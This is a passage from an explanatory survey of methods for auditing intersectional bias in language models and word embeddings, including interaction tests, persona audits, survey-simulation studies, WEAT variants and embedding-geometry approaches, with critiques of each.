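| "Worse than each part", shuffled labels | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
| "Worse than each part", random sign flips | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| ADDIS | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

With shuffled labels, the common rule raised false alarms in every dataset. Random sign flips almost eliminated the false alarms, but the rule then missed two-thirds of the real interactions because it still measured distance from the average instead of the sum. When a fairly small interaction was at a right angle to the combined effect, the rule found none of the planted cases and ADDIS found 53%. When the interaction lay along the combined effect, the rule found 43% and ADDIS found 38%.

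The 84% figure probably overstates ADDIS's performance. The planted pattern copied interactions that ADDIS had found in real answers, and Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison unfair. A more traditional method, which tests each questionnaire item separately for an interaction, found 76% of the same cases when it allowed for different amounts of noise in different groups. When the whole interaction was in a single item, the traditional method found 97% and ADDIS only 53%, although nearly half of the traditional method's flags were false in that case. ADDIS is better suited to interactions spread thinly over many answers.

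### Thirteen models and 10,000 Indian personas

For the audit, Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 personas that combined gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Each prompt described an everyday scene. One described a woman waiting for a ferry, with passing mentions that her family belonged to the Kamma community and that she was Hindu, lesbian, a young adult and lower middle class. The model then rated 82 statements, such as "This person is the life of the party", on a five-point scale. The statements covered five broad personality traits, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression.

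Each persona's attributes were assigned independently, except that religion had to fit the caste. In real populations, caste and class are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Independent assignment avoids this problem, but the results describe how models respond to labels, not how bias affects people in India. After excluding pairs that combined caste with religion and any pair with fewer than 50 personas, 738 pairs remained.

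Across 13 open models of up to 24 billion parameters, the common rule with shuffled labels flagged an average of 7.1% of the pairs, or 52 per model. ADDIS flagged 3.0%, or 22. Only about nine pairs per model were on both lists. The common rule therefore flagged many pairs that ADDIS classified as two biases added together, and it missed more than half of the pairs that ADDIS flagged.

Gender identity and sexual orientation showed the strongest interaction in every model. In all 13 models, personas who were both transgender and queer received higher extraversion scores than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict. The differences were small in practice. A typical model scored these personas 0.28 points lower on anxiety than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, most models still showed an interaction, but the reduction in anxiety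 weakened or disappeared in most of them. The audit therefore gives better evidence that the two labels interact than of how the interaction changes the way models portray these personas.

Assigning gender and orientation independently also created contradictory personas, such as a man described as lesbian, and ADDIS flagged that pair in nine models. A strong interaction in one pair shifts the additive predictions for other pairs with the same gender or orientation, so part of the pattern could come from how the models respond to contradictory personas.

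A counterfactual test avoids this problem. Rahul and colleagues took the same persona and wrote four versions that differed only in two labels:

interaction = (transgender, queer) − (transgender, heterosexual) − (man, queer) + (man, heterosexual)

The researchers expected almost no interaction between a change from adult to senior citizen and a change from middle class to upper middle class, so they used that interaction as a yardstick. The interaction between "transgender" and "queer" was about five times the yardstick and exceeded it in all 13 models. The interaction between "woman" and "queer" clearly exceeded it in only five.

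The same test found an interaction between caste and class that the main audit had missed. The main audit had 31 caste values and six classes, which left only about 54 personas for each combination. Changing "Brahmin" to "Dalit" and "rich" to "poor working class" produced an interaction larger than the yardstick in 12 of the 13 models. Models generally gave poor Dalit personas higher conscientiousness scores and lower extraversion scores than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. Their conscientiousness scores could still be low, because both labels could lower the score and the interaction could offset only part of the drop.

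The caste result also depends on the list of categories used. The list mixes broad ranks such as Brahmin, communities such as Kamma and administrative classes, and it has separate entries for "Dalit" and "SC" (Scheduled Caste), although the two largely overlap. Rahul and colleagues call the list a simplification.

### When the answer scale creates an interaction

Rounding can make two additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose a model's underlying score for a statement is 2.2, each of two labels adds 0.2, and the model's answer is the score rounded to the nearest whole number. The answer is still 2 with either label alone, because the score is only 2.4, but it changes to 3 with both labels, because the score reaches 2.6.

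This weakens the error control of ADDIS. On artificial data rounded to whole-number questionnaire answers, ADDIS raised at least one false flag in 20% of the datasets, against a target of 5%. The rate is 40% if false flags include pairs in which rounding alone created an interaction large enough to detect. The other published methods did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of the datasets. Real questionnaire answers are also whole numbers, so the problem affects the whole audit, and a single flagged pair is only tentative evidence of an interaction. About half of the flagged pairs were flagged again when Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit on new personas with five of the models. The main results for gender identity and sexual orientation held up better, including in a statistical model designed for ordered answers.

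HINTER's rule has the same weakness to a greater degree. When applied to the counterfactual personas, it flagged every comparison in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every item in simulated data where the effects only added together. HINTER can still find inputs on which a model fails, but those failures are poor evidence of an interaction.

Whether two effects add depends on the scale. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white men, 30% of white women, 40% of Black men and 20% of Black women. In percentage points, the additive prediction for Black women is 30 + 40 − 60 = 10%, so their actual rate is 10 points higher than predicted. In ratios, there is no interaction, because women of both races are selected half as often as men of the same race. Percentage points are more useful for counting the people affected, and ratios fit the four-fifths rule. Auditors should choose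 a scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that makes an interaction appear or disappear.

### Real subgroups and simulated ones

The sum of separate effects is a convenient baseline for a model, but real groups might not follow it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used survey data to test whether they do in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents, especially for groups that are rare in ordinary samples. For example, a large American survey may reach only about thirty Black Republicans, but a model can simulate a thousand.

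Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center from 2017 to 2021 and grouped respondents by up to three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. For each group and question, they calculated how its answers differed from the population's. On worry about paying bills, for example, 34% of all respondents chose "a lot", compared with 12% of those earning $100,000 or more. They then looked for the weights α and β that best fit

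difference for A and B together ≈ α × difference for A + β × difference for B

Perfect addition means that both weights are 1. For real groups, the median of each weight was 0.95. Groups became more distinctive as identities combined, but only by about as much as addition predicts. This result describes average answers to multiple-choice questions in one country, so it doesn't rule out strong interactions in the lives of individuals.

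Eight models were each asked to divide 1,000 hypothetical respondents with a given profile among the answers to each question. The study then examined each model's errors to find out which identities it had used. Suppose a model makes one typical error about Black respondents and another about Republicans. If it uses both identities for a Black Republican, it should make both errors. If it uses only "Republican", it should repeat the error it makes about Republicans in general.

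For every pair of identities and every question, the test used cosine similarity to compare the model's error for the pair with the sum of its errors for the two identities separately, and with whichever of those two errors was closer. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the single error was closer than the sum in 78.4% of comparisons.

That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because the rules favour the single error. It is the better of two candidates, chosen after the result is known. When the two errors point in nearly the same direction, random variation decides the winner. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the contest on artificial cases in which they knew the truth. They built these from GPT-4o-mini's own errors and added the amount by which its answers varied between repeated runs. The single error won 40.3% of contests when the truth was exact addition, and 84.3%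 when the truth was a single identity. The observed figure lies

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

of the way from addition to a single identity. When each model was calibrated on its own random variation, all eight scored between 0.83 and 0.95, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. A high score does not always mean that the model ignored the other identity completely, since a very uneven mixture also points mostly in one direction. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, made almost no difference.

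The models often kept the less informative identity. The five models tested on all the surveys kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than race was the stronger influence on real answers, and religion 5 points less often. They kept gender 12.5 points more often than it was the stronger influence. GPT-4o-mini tended to drop minority identities ("Black", "Hispanic", "atheist" and "Jewish") but keep "White". The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training underused race just as much as the finished version, so training to follow instructions and avoid offence does not explain the pattern in that model.

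Most of the inaccuracy in these simulations comes from the model's predictions for each single group, so combining those predictions better would not make the simulations accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o-mini's own predictions for single identities, and the result was slightly worse than its direct answers. When they added up the single groups' real answers instead, the average error fell from about 24% of respondents in the wrong category to about 6%.

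### Why few interactions can go with a missing identity

Rahul and colleagues found that most pairs of labels do not interact detectably, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models rarely add two identities together. Both can be true, because the studies compare a combination with different things. Suppose a model estimates support for a policy as follows:

| What the prompt states | Estimated support |
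|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% |
| Black | 70% |
| Republican | 30% |
| Black and Republican | 30% |
| White and Republican | 30% |
| Black and Democrat | 70% |
| White and Democrat | 70% |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared prompts that state one identity with prompts that state two or three. On that comparison, "Black" adds 20 points and "Republican" subtracts 20, so adding the two effects predicts 50% for a Black Republican. The model answers 30%, the same as when the prompt states only "Republican".

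Rahul and colleagues stated all six attributes in every prompt. In the last four rows of the table, which always state both race and party, race makes no difference, so the interaction is zero (30 − 30 − 70 + 70 = 0). ADDIS would detect no problem, even though the model ignored the person's race. An audit that finds few interactions therefore does not show that the model took every identity into account.

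The studies also measure different outcomes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could compare simulated opinions with those of real people. Rahul and colleagues had no record of how extraverted or anxious people in each Indian group are, so they measured differences in treatment rather than accuracy.

The choice of comparison also affects a study of models' preferences. In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two groups should benefit from a policy, such as better healthcare, and converted the choices into a score for each group. The 15 groups were "people in general", men, women, four racial groups and the eight combinations of race and gender. Among the combinations, all three models ranked Black women highest and White men lowest. In Qwen 2.5, the score gap between "women" and "men" plus the gap between "Black" and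 "White" came to 5.17, but the actual gap between Black women and White men was 4.12. The sum exceeded the actual gap in all three models, by 26% to 40%, and Sainath concludes that audits of single attributes overestimate the most extreme gap.

That conclusion holds for audits that use the bare labels. In Qwen 2.5, "women" scored 2.19 points above "men", but the gap between women and men of the same race was only 0.76 to 1.35 points. If an auditor instead averages the gender gap over the four races and the racial gap over the two genders, the two averages from the published scores add up to within 4% of the actual gap in all three models. The effects of gender and race are nearly additive in these combinations, but "women" and "men" have a stronger effect when used alone.

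### Legal claims and fairness scores

*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) uses the interaction to tell apart kinds of discrimination that law and social theory distinguish.

| Type | Separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One attribute | No |
| Multiple | Both attributes | No |
| Intersectional | Neither attribute | Yes |
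| Compounded | Both attributes | Yes |

The distinction can decide whether a victim has a case. Someone who suffers multiple discrimination can bring a separate complaint about each attribute, but if the discrimination is purely intersectional, all of those complaints may fail. Kanubala and Valera give the example of *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, a dispute over a pension for a same-sex partner. The scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60, which Irish law had not allowed gay men of Parris's age to do. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone, and refused to recognise their combination as a further ground.

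Another of their examples is less clear evidence of an interaction. They cite a hiring experiment in Germany in which women with Turkish names received fewer interview invitations than women with German names, and women with Turkish names who wore a headscarf received fewer still. A penalty for the name plus a separate penalty for the headscarf would produce the same results. Detecting an interaction would also require the invitation rate for women with German names who wore a headscarf.

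Kanubala and Valera tested whether common fairness measures reflect these distinctions. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions, one without bias and one for each type in the table, and scored them with several measures, including the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues and versions of differential fairness. Strengthening either the separate effects or the interaction raised the scores, so an auditor cannot tell from the score alone which kind of bias produced it. This also follows from the formulas. Tools A and B both have an ε of ln 2, or 0.69, because ε depends only on the largest ratio between groups.

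They also report that scores on the measures were higher for multiple discrimination than for intersectional discrimination. That ranking is weaker evidence, because it depends on how strong they made each bias. Their intersectional data also do not quite match their definition. They added the interaction by changing the decision rule for only one of the four groups, which normally also changes the averages for that group's race and gender. In Tool B, for example, penalizing only Black women lowers the average for all women from 60% to 45%.

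### Harm without an interaction

The idea that intersectional bias must exceed a sum comes from Crenshaw, who wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She was explaining why feminist theory and antiracist policy could not fix the exclusion of Black women simply by adding them to an existing framework. Her claim is about how institutions, laws and political movements treat people, and a regression on questionnaire scores tests only a narrow version of it. Rahul and colleagues call theirs a working definition, not the theory's own. Rennard and Xypolopoulos likewise say that additive survey answers neither capture nor contradict the theory's account of structures and experience.

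Ovalle and colleagues explain that intersectionality covers much more than statistical interaction. They draw on six themes from the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge: social justice, inequality, power, context, complexity and the relations between them. These themes raise questions such as who decided which groups an audit would cover and whether the people affected had a say in the system's design. Researchers can't answer either question by estimating an interaction term. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject comparisons between subgroups, but they want researchers to connect the results to the social conditions that produced them.

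Crenshaw's account covers the combined effects of racism and sexism as well as interactions between them. Tool A has no interaction, yet it selects Black women at half the rate of white men. It would get a perfect score on a fairness measure that responded only to interactions. An interaction can also be favourable. If Tool A selected 35% of Black women instead of 30%, the interaction would favour them by 5 percentage points, but they would still be the group selected least often.

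An auditor should therefore report the full gap first and use the interaction to decide what to repair. In Tool A, women's average rate is 10 points below men's, and Black applicants' average rate is 20 points below white applicants'. Adding 10 points for women and 20 for Black applicants brings all four groups to 60%. In Tool B, both average gaps are 15 points. Adding 15 points for women and 15 for Black applicants equalises the averages for race and gender, but leaves white women and Black men at 75% and Black women and white men at 60%. Tool B needs a correction specifically for Black women, but an audit that checked race and gender separately would have found no gap left to repair after these adjustments.

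## Testing named combinations in an embedding

The earlier tests of combinations all required the model to answer something. An auditor can also look for biased associations directly in the embeddings, using names to represent groups and word lists to represent stereotypes. The standard method is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017).

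### From reaction times to cosines

The embedding test adapts the Implicit Association Test, a 1998 psychology experiment in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a category with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Another round reverses the pairing. People tend to be faster when the paired ideas seem similar to them, so psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. The embedding test replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

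The auditor supplies four sets of words: two target sets X and Y of equal size, such as White and Black names, and two attribute sets A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score,

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

and the effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

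The cosines in this example are invented.

| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Greg | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Jamal | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The White names average 0.12 and the Black names 0.04. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.045, so d is 0.08 / 0.045, or about 1.8. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The maximum is 2, when all the names within each group have the same score.

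All four names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, so a large d does not mean that the embedding places Black names near unpleasant words. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores, so d would still be 1.8 if every s were a tenth as large. An auditor should therefore publish the average scores along with d.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor reassigns the names to X and Y at random and counts how often the resulting difference is larger than the real one. Two names per group allow only six assignments. None of them gives a larger difference here, but a random assignment would match the real one one time in six, so the evidence is weak. Eight names per group allow 12,870 assignments, and 32 per group allow far too many to list. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*,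 Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random assignments, fitted a normal curve to the results and took the p-value from its tail.

They ran the test on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced every psychological finding they tried. Four of the effect sizes were:

| Comparison | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
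| White or Black names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, with career or family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Young or old people's names, with pleasant or unpleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The effects in the two columns have the same direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the first column reflects variation among people and the second reflects variation among words. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some Black names that were too rare in the web text, so the race result covers only the more common ones.

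An association in an embedding can reflect the actual division of labour rather than prejudice. In a version of the test that scores one word at a time, the strength of an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

### Putting a combination into the test

Nothing in the formula prevents an auditor from using Black women's names as a target set. The difficulty is the choice of the other set. A comparison with White men's names changes race and gender at once, so a large d may be two biases added together. With names for all four groups, the auditor can calculate the interaction from the average scores, just as with selection rates:

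interaction = Black women − White women − Black men + White men

*Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) compared the names of Black women and of Mexican American women with those of White men. The attribute words were stereotypes of each group that participants had given in an earlier survey.

They also had to deal with contextual embeddings, in which a name has a different vector in every sentence. With five words in each of the four sets and only two sentences per word, there are already 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions of the test. Earlier researchers had mostly used a few artificial sentences such as "This is Aisha". Guo and Caliskan treated the possible results as a distribution and sampled from it:

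1. Collect sentences containing each word from Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Pick one sentence at random for each word, and calculate d from the resulting vectors.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take a weighted average of the 10,000 values of d, with less weight for the noisier ones.

The spread of the values shows how much the bias depends on context, which a single d would hide. The table gives some of the averages for four models from 2018 and 2019.

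| Comparison | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White or Black names, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male or female names, career or family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| White men or Black women, stereotypes of each | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| White men or Mexican American women, stereotypes of each | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

In BERT and GPT, the gender test in the second row gave a larger effect than any of Guo and Caliskan's four intersectional tests, so their figures don't support their conclusion that intersectional groups face the strongest biases in every model. The rows also use different attribute words, and the intersectional tests use words chosen because people already associate them with those groups.

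Nearly all the results, even the 0.02, are statistically significant, but mostly because there were 10,000 samples. An auditor can draw more samples without adding any new names. Five of the significant tests lost significance when only 1,000 samples were used.

GPT-2's low scores may also owe something to the shape of its embedding space. Its vectors nearly all point the same way: Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen ones. A shared component can swamp the differences that matter. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. Ono and colleagues subtract the average vector and then rescale the space so that it varies equally in every direction:

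z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where x is the original vector, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary. They applied this correction to the ten original association tests in seven older models. More than 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to not significant or the reverse, and effect sizes moved in both directions. For the models with the most uneven spaces, the corrected vectors also did better on standard tests of similarity in meaning, which is a reason to trust them more. Earlier association tests on such models, including those of Guo and Caliskan, need rechecking before anyone relies on their size or ranking.

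### Finding words tied to the combination alone

Guo and Caliskan also tried to detect the stereotypes themselves. They distinguish words associated with an intersectional group from "emergent" words, which are associated with the group but with neither of its parts. Their example is "hair weaves", which Americans associate with Black women but not with women or Black people in general. The method uses the one-word version of the association test on GloVe vectors. For Black women, in the simplest case of two races and two genders, it works as follows:

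1. Compare each candidate word's similarity to Black women's names with its similarity to the names of Black men, White women and White men in turn.
2. Keep the word if its score exceeds a threshold in at least one of these comparisons.
3. Compare the surviving words again, this time with women against men and with Black people against White people.
4. Remove words that exceed the threshold for either single category. The rest are emergent.

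The formula in the paper's appendix is looser than this description because it keeps a word that passes any one of the last step's checks.

The test of the method used 98 words, most from the survey of stereotypes and the rest unrelated to any group. The "chance" figure is the share of these words that truly belong to the category.

| Task | True words | Accuracy | Reported chance rate | Accuracy of rejecting every word |
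|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, all associated words | 14 | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all associated words | 13 | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent words | 9 | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, emergent words | 6 | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

The reported chance rates make the method look far better than it is. Accuracy counts correct rejections as well as correct finds, so a program that rejected all 98 words would have been more accurate than the method on every task. A detector with lower accuracy than that can still be useful if it finds most of the true words and raises only some false alarms, but the result in the last row is poor however its errors are divided. An accuracy of 65.3% means 34 errors, of which at most 6 can be missed words, so at least 28 were false alarms. Guo and Caliskan also chose the thresholds on the same 98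 words, which inflates the figures further.

The definition of "emergent" also has a problem, which an invented example illustrates. Each row gives a word's similarity to four groups of names, relative to its similarity to White men's names. The example assumes a threshold of 0.5, includes Black women's names in the lists for both women and Black people, and leaves out the standardisation for simplicity.

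| Word | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Women minus men | Black minus White | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Emergent |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Emergent |
| R | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Removed |

The method gives P and Q the same result, although P is linked only to Black women and Q's association is the sum of a link to women and a link to Black people. It discards R, which is also linked only to Black women and more strongly than P, because Black women's scores for R raise the averages for women and for Black people. The interaction formula handles all three correctly, giving 0.8 for P, 0 for Q and 1.2 for R.

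### Three geometric ideas of a combination

Other researchers have started from different ideas of where a combination lies in the embedding space. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *WordBias*, count a word as associated with a combination if it is close to each of the parts. Their interactive tool represents a group by the average vector of its words, such as "he" and "him" for men. It then scores every word in the vocabulary on axes such as gender, race, religion and class:

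score(w) = cosine distance(w, group 1) − cosine distance(w, group 2)

where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, words in the top quarter for "Black", "Muslim" and "male" included "gun", "thugs" and "assassination". Those for "rich", "old" and "white" included "castle", "golfing" and "aristocratic".

This approach lets an auditor browse many combinations without finding names for each, which is useful for groups such as poor women. But it misses words such as "hair weaves" that are close to the combination but to neither part. It also gives little evidence about whether the embedding treats the combination as more than its parts, since a word with two separate biases will appear on the list. Ghai and colleagues warn that if most words score near zero on an axis, a word with almost no bias can have a percentile rank in the top quarter.

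Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, instead studied how fully an embedding represents Black women as women and as Black. He used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. He drew ten names of Black women, ten of White women and ten words for femaleness, and calculated how dissimilar every pair of the 30 items was. He then compared the results with two idealised patterns, each of which groups the female words with one set of names, either Black women's or White women's, and separates them from the other set. He repeated this for 100 samples and did the same for Blackness with the names of Black women and Black men. For BERT he used words in simple sentences such as "The Black woman is here". The table shows how well each pattern fitted.

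| Embedding | Concept | Fit with Black women | Fit with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Female | 0.091 | 0.669 (White women) |
| GloVe | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 (Black men) |
| BERT | Female | 0.050 | 0.110 (White women) |
| BERT | Black | 0.253 | 0.289 (Black men) |

In both embeddings, Black women were further from "female" than White women were, and further from "Black" than Black men were. This matches Crenshaw's argument that people tend to picture women as white and Black people as men. The differences in BERT are small, though, and rare names may explain part of the GloVe result, because an embedding has little text from which to learn that a rare name is female. Lepori found a sign of this problem in BERT, where female words were more closely associated with Black men's names than with Black women's. White names showed the expected pattern, so he stopped using names for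 that model. His word list for the concept "Black" is also a doubtful measure of Black identity in America, because it was mostly names of countries.

The two idealised patterns differ only on pairs of a name and a concept word. Comparing them therefore shows only which group is closer to the concept, and it cannot detect a stereotype such as "aggressive" unless the auditor adds words for it. Lepori adds that the method can provide evidence of intersectional bias, but finding no difference does not show that an embedding is free of it.

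A third idea is that the combination lies where the separate biases overlap. In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022) first find the directions along which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ, and do the same for race and religion. They then look for the single direction u, of length 1, that lies closest to all of these sets of directions:

u = the direction that maximises Σ (u · v)²

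where the sum runs over every direction v found for every attribute. Suppose gender varies along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and race along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The shared direction is (0, 1, 0), where the sum reaches 2. If gender varied only along (1, 0, 0) and race only along (0, 0, 1), every direction in the plane between them would give the same sum of 1, and the method would have no reason to prefer any of them.

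Cheng and colleagues want to remove intersectional bias from embeddings, and they also use "hair weaves" as their example. But a word tied to neither gender nor race alone has no component along a direction that belongs to both, so the method would miss the kind of bias that motivates it. A single direction also has only two ends, too few to represent the different stereotypes of several groups. Cheng and colleagues compared their direction with one built from the names of intersectional groups. It matched better than the gender or race directions did, but most of the similarities were close to zero, which they attribute partly to the short lists of names.

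### Gender, race and class in English text

*Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, uses the same idea as WordBias. Its procedure, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction, subtracts a word's similarity to one group from its similarity to the opposite group, for example "rich" from "poor", and repeats this for a second attribute. The two differences place the word in one of four quadrants, such as "White and rich". Charlesworth and colleagues then count the words in each quadrant and examine their meaning.

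As a check, they placed 143 occupations and compared the results with US labour statistics. White men had 59% of the occupations in the GloVe vectors and 48% in the statistics, while Black women had 9% and 5%. These shares were similar, but the method did much worse on individual occupations. It put 57% of them in the correct quadrant for gender and race, compared with 48% for putting every occupation under White men. For race and class it got 51% right, slightly less than the 53% for always answering "White and rich". Accuracy rose to about 70% for occupations whose workforce clearly belonged to one quadrant. The method therefore captures broad patterns and strong stereotypes, but the position of a single word near the middle of the plot is weak evidence.

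They then placed 100 personality traits, such as "honest" and "bossy". In the same vectors, 59% of the traits fell to White men and 5% to Black women. After rescaling the axes to even out the numbers, Charlesworth and colleagues found that traits linked to powerful groups were also more flattering, especially for the rich:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 78% positive | 69% positive |
| Poor | 26% positive | 21% positive |

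They describe this advantage as amplified at the intersections, but the figures are close to a simple sum of the two separate effects. The interaction is 78 − 69 − 26 + 21, or 4 points, while the gap between rich and poor is about 50. A small interaction is unsurprising because each word's position combines two separate scores, and no group of names represents the combination itself.

The counts depend heavily on the embedding, as the shares of traits show:

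| Embedding | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, smaller corpus | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| BERT, three ways of extracting vectors | 26–35% | 45–61% | 2–9% | 6–19% |

White men have the largest share of traits in the three older sets of fixed vectors, but White women have the largest share in BERT. The very low share for Black women also changes from one embedding to another. In every case, though, the two White groups together have at least 64% of the traits. Charlesworth and colleagues interpret this as the dominance of White people in English text.

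### Newer embedding models

The embeddings in those studies date from 2019 or earlier. Companies now sell models that turn whole texts into embeddings for search and matching. In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo tested five of these models by applying the one-word association test to the 100,000 most frequent English words.

| Model | Words closer to the male list than the female list | Words closer to the White list than the Black list |
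|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 54% | 95% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 67% | 85% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 71% | 82% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 86% | 91% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 37% | 81% |

The gender result differs between models even in direction, so findings from GloVe can't be assumed to hold for other models. The race result is consistent but hard to interpret. Most common English words have nothing to do with race, yet over 80% of them fall on the White side, so the midpoint between the two lists can hardly be neutral. One likely reason is that the lists, which ChatGPT wrote, consist largely of nationalities. "American", "British" and "Canadian" stand for White people, and English words in general would naturally be closer to these than to "Congolese" or "Haitian". The Black list also includes "Egyptian", although the current US standard puts North Africans in a separate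 category. Charlesworth and colleagues also used nationalities among their race words, so their count of "White" traits may have the same weakness.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested embedding models from the newer Gemma and Qwen3 families on the language of job advertisements. They compared "agentic" wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", with "communal" wording, such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The effect sizes for gender ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, so large associations like those Caliskan and colleagues found in 2017 persist in at least some current models. Such scores may not predict how a model treats applicants. Chuthamsatid and colleagues measured gender and race separately, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi used the association test only for gender, so neither study of newer models tested combinations.

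### The groups and words an auditor must supply

An auditor can run these tests only on groups that someone has already thought of. Psychologists' word lists for the Implicit Association Test covered only one intersectional group, Black women, so Guo and Caliskan had to find names for Mexican American women elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues' method needs no word lists for combinations, but it still needs them for each part of a combination. WordBias searches the whole vocabulary for associated words and has built-in axes for attributes such as gender, race, religion and age, but users must supply the words for any other axis. An American auditor might never add one for caste, and would then miss biases attached to certain Indian surnames. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) uses this example to argue for extending the association test to groups that an algorithm finds for itself.

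## Finding groups and biases without naming them first

Unsupervised bias enumeration is the problem of finding both the groups and their biased associations in a word embedding without a list of sensitive attributes. Nathaniel Swinger, Maria De-Arteaga, Neil Heffernan, Mark Leiserson and Adam Kalai introduced it, along with an algorithm, in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*. The auditor supplies an embedding and a list of names. The algorithm sorts the names into groups and ordinary words into topics, then reports which words in each topic are more closely associated with which group.

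Swinger and colleagues give two main reasons for not naming groups in advance. First, racial categories vary with context, so a list that suits one country can miss the divisions that matter in another. Second, nobody can write a test for every combination of attributes, and even 12 groups allow 66 pairwise comparisons. In Microsoft's *What are the biases in my data?*, Kalai adds that he often hears people struggle to work out which groups their system might discriminate against.

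### Two patterns in the geometry

In a word embedding, the vectors between pairs of words that are related in the same way are often nearly parallel. For example, the vector from "John" to "Mary" points in almost the same direction as the vector from "king" to "queen". If the vector from "cab driver" to "hostess" is also nearly parallel to the vector from a group of male names to a group of female names, the embedding associates those jobs with gender.

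Swinger and colleagues found that the vectors for names cluster by gender, religion and other social divisions, and that those for ordinary words cluster into topics such as food, education, occupations and sports. The name clusters serve as the groups to compare, and comparing words within the same topic keeps the results meaningful. For example, comparing "hostess" with "cab driver" can reveal a stereotype about work, but comparing "hostess" with "bagel" would mostly reflect the difference between jobs and food.

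### From a list of names to a table of associations

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Collect first names from US birth records for 1938 to 2017. Keep those that occur at least 1,000 times and have a vector in the embedding.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell names from other words, and drop the 20% of names that look least like names. The aim is to remove cases such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect a month and a state.
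3. Scale every vector to length 1 and cluster the names into 12 groups.
4. Cluster the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 topics.
5. Within each topic, assign every word to the name group with the most similar average vector. For each group, keep the three words that lean most strongly towards it.
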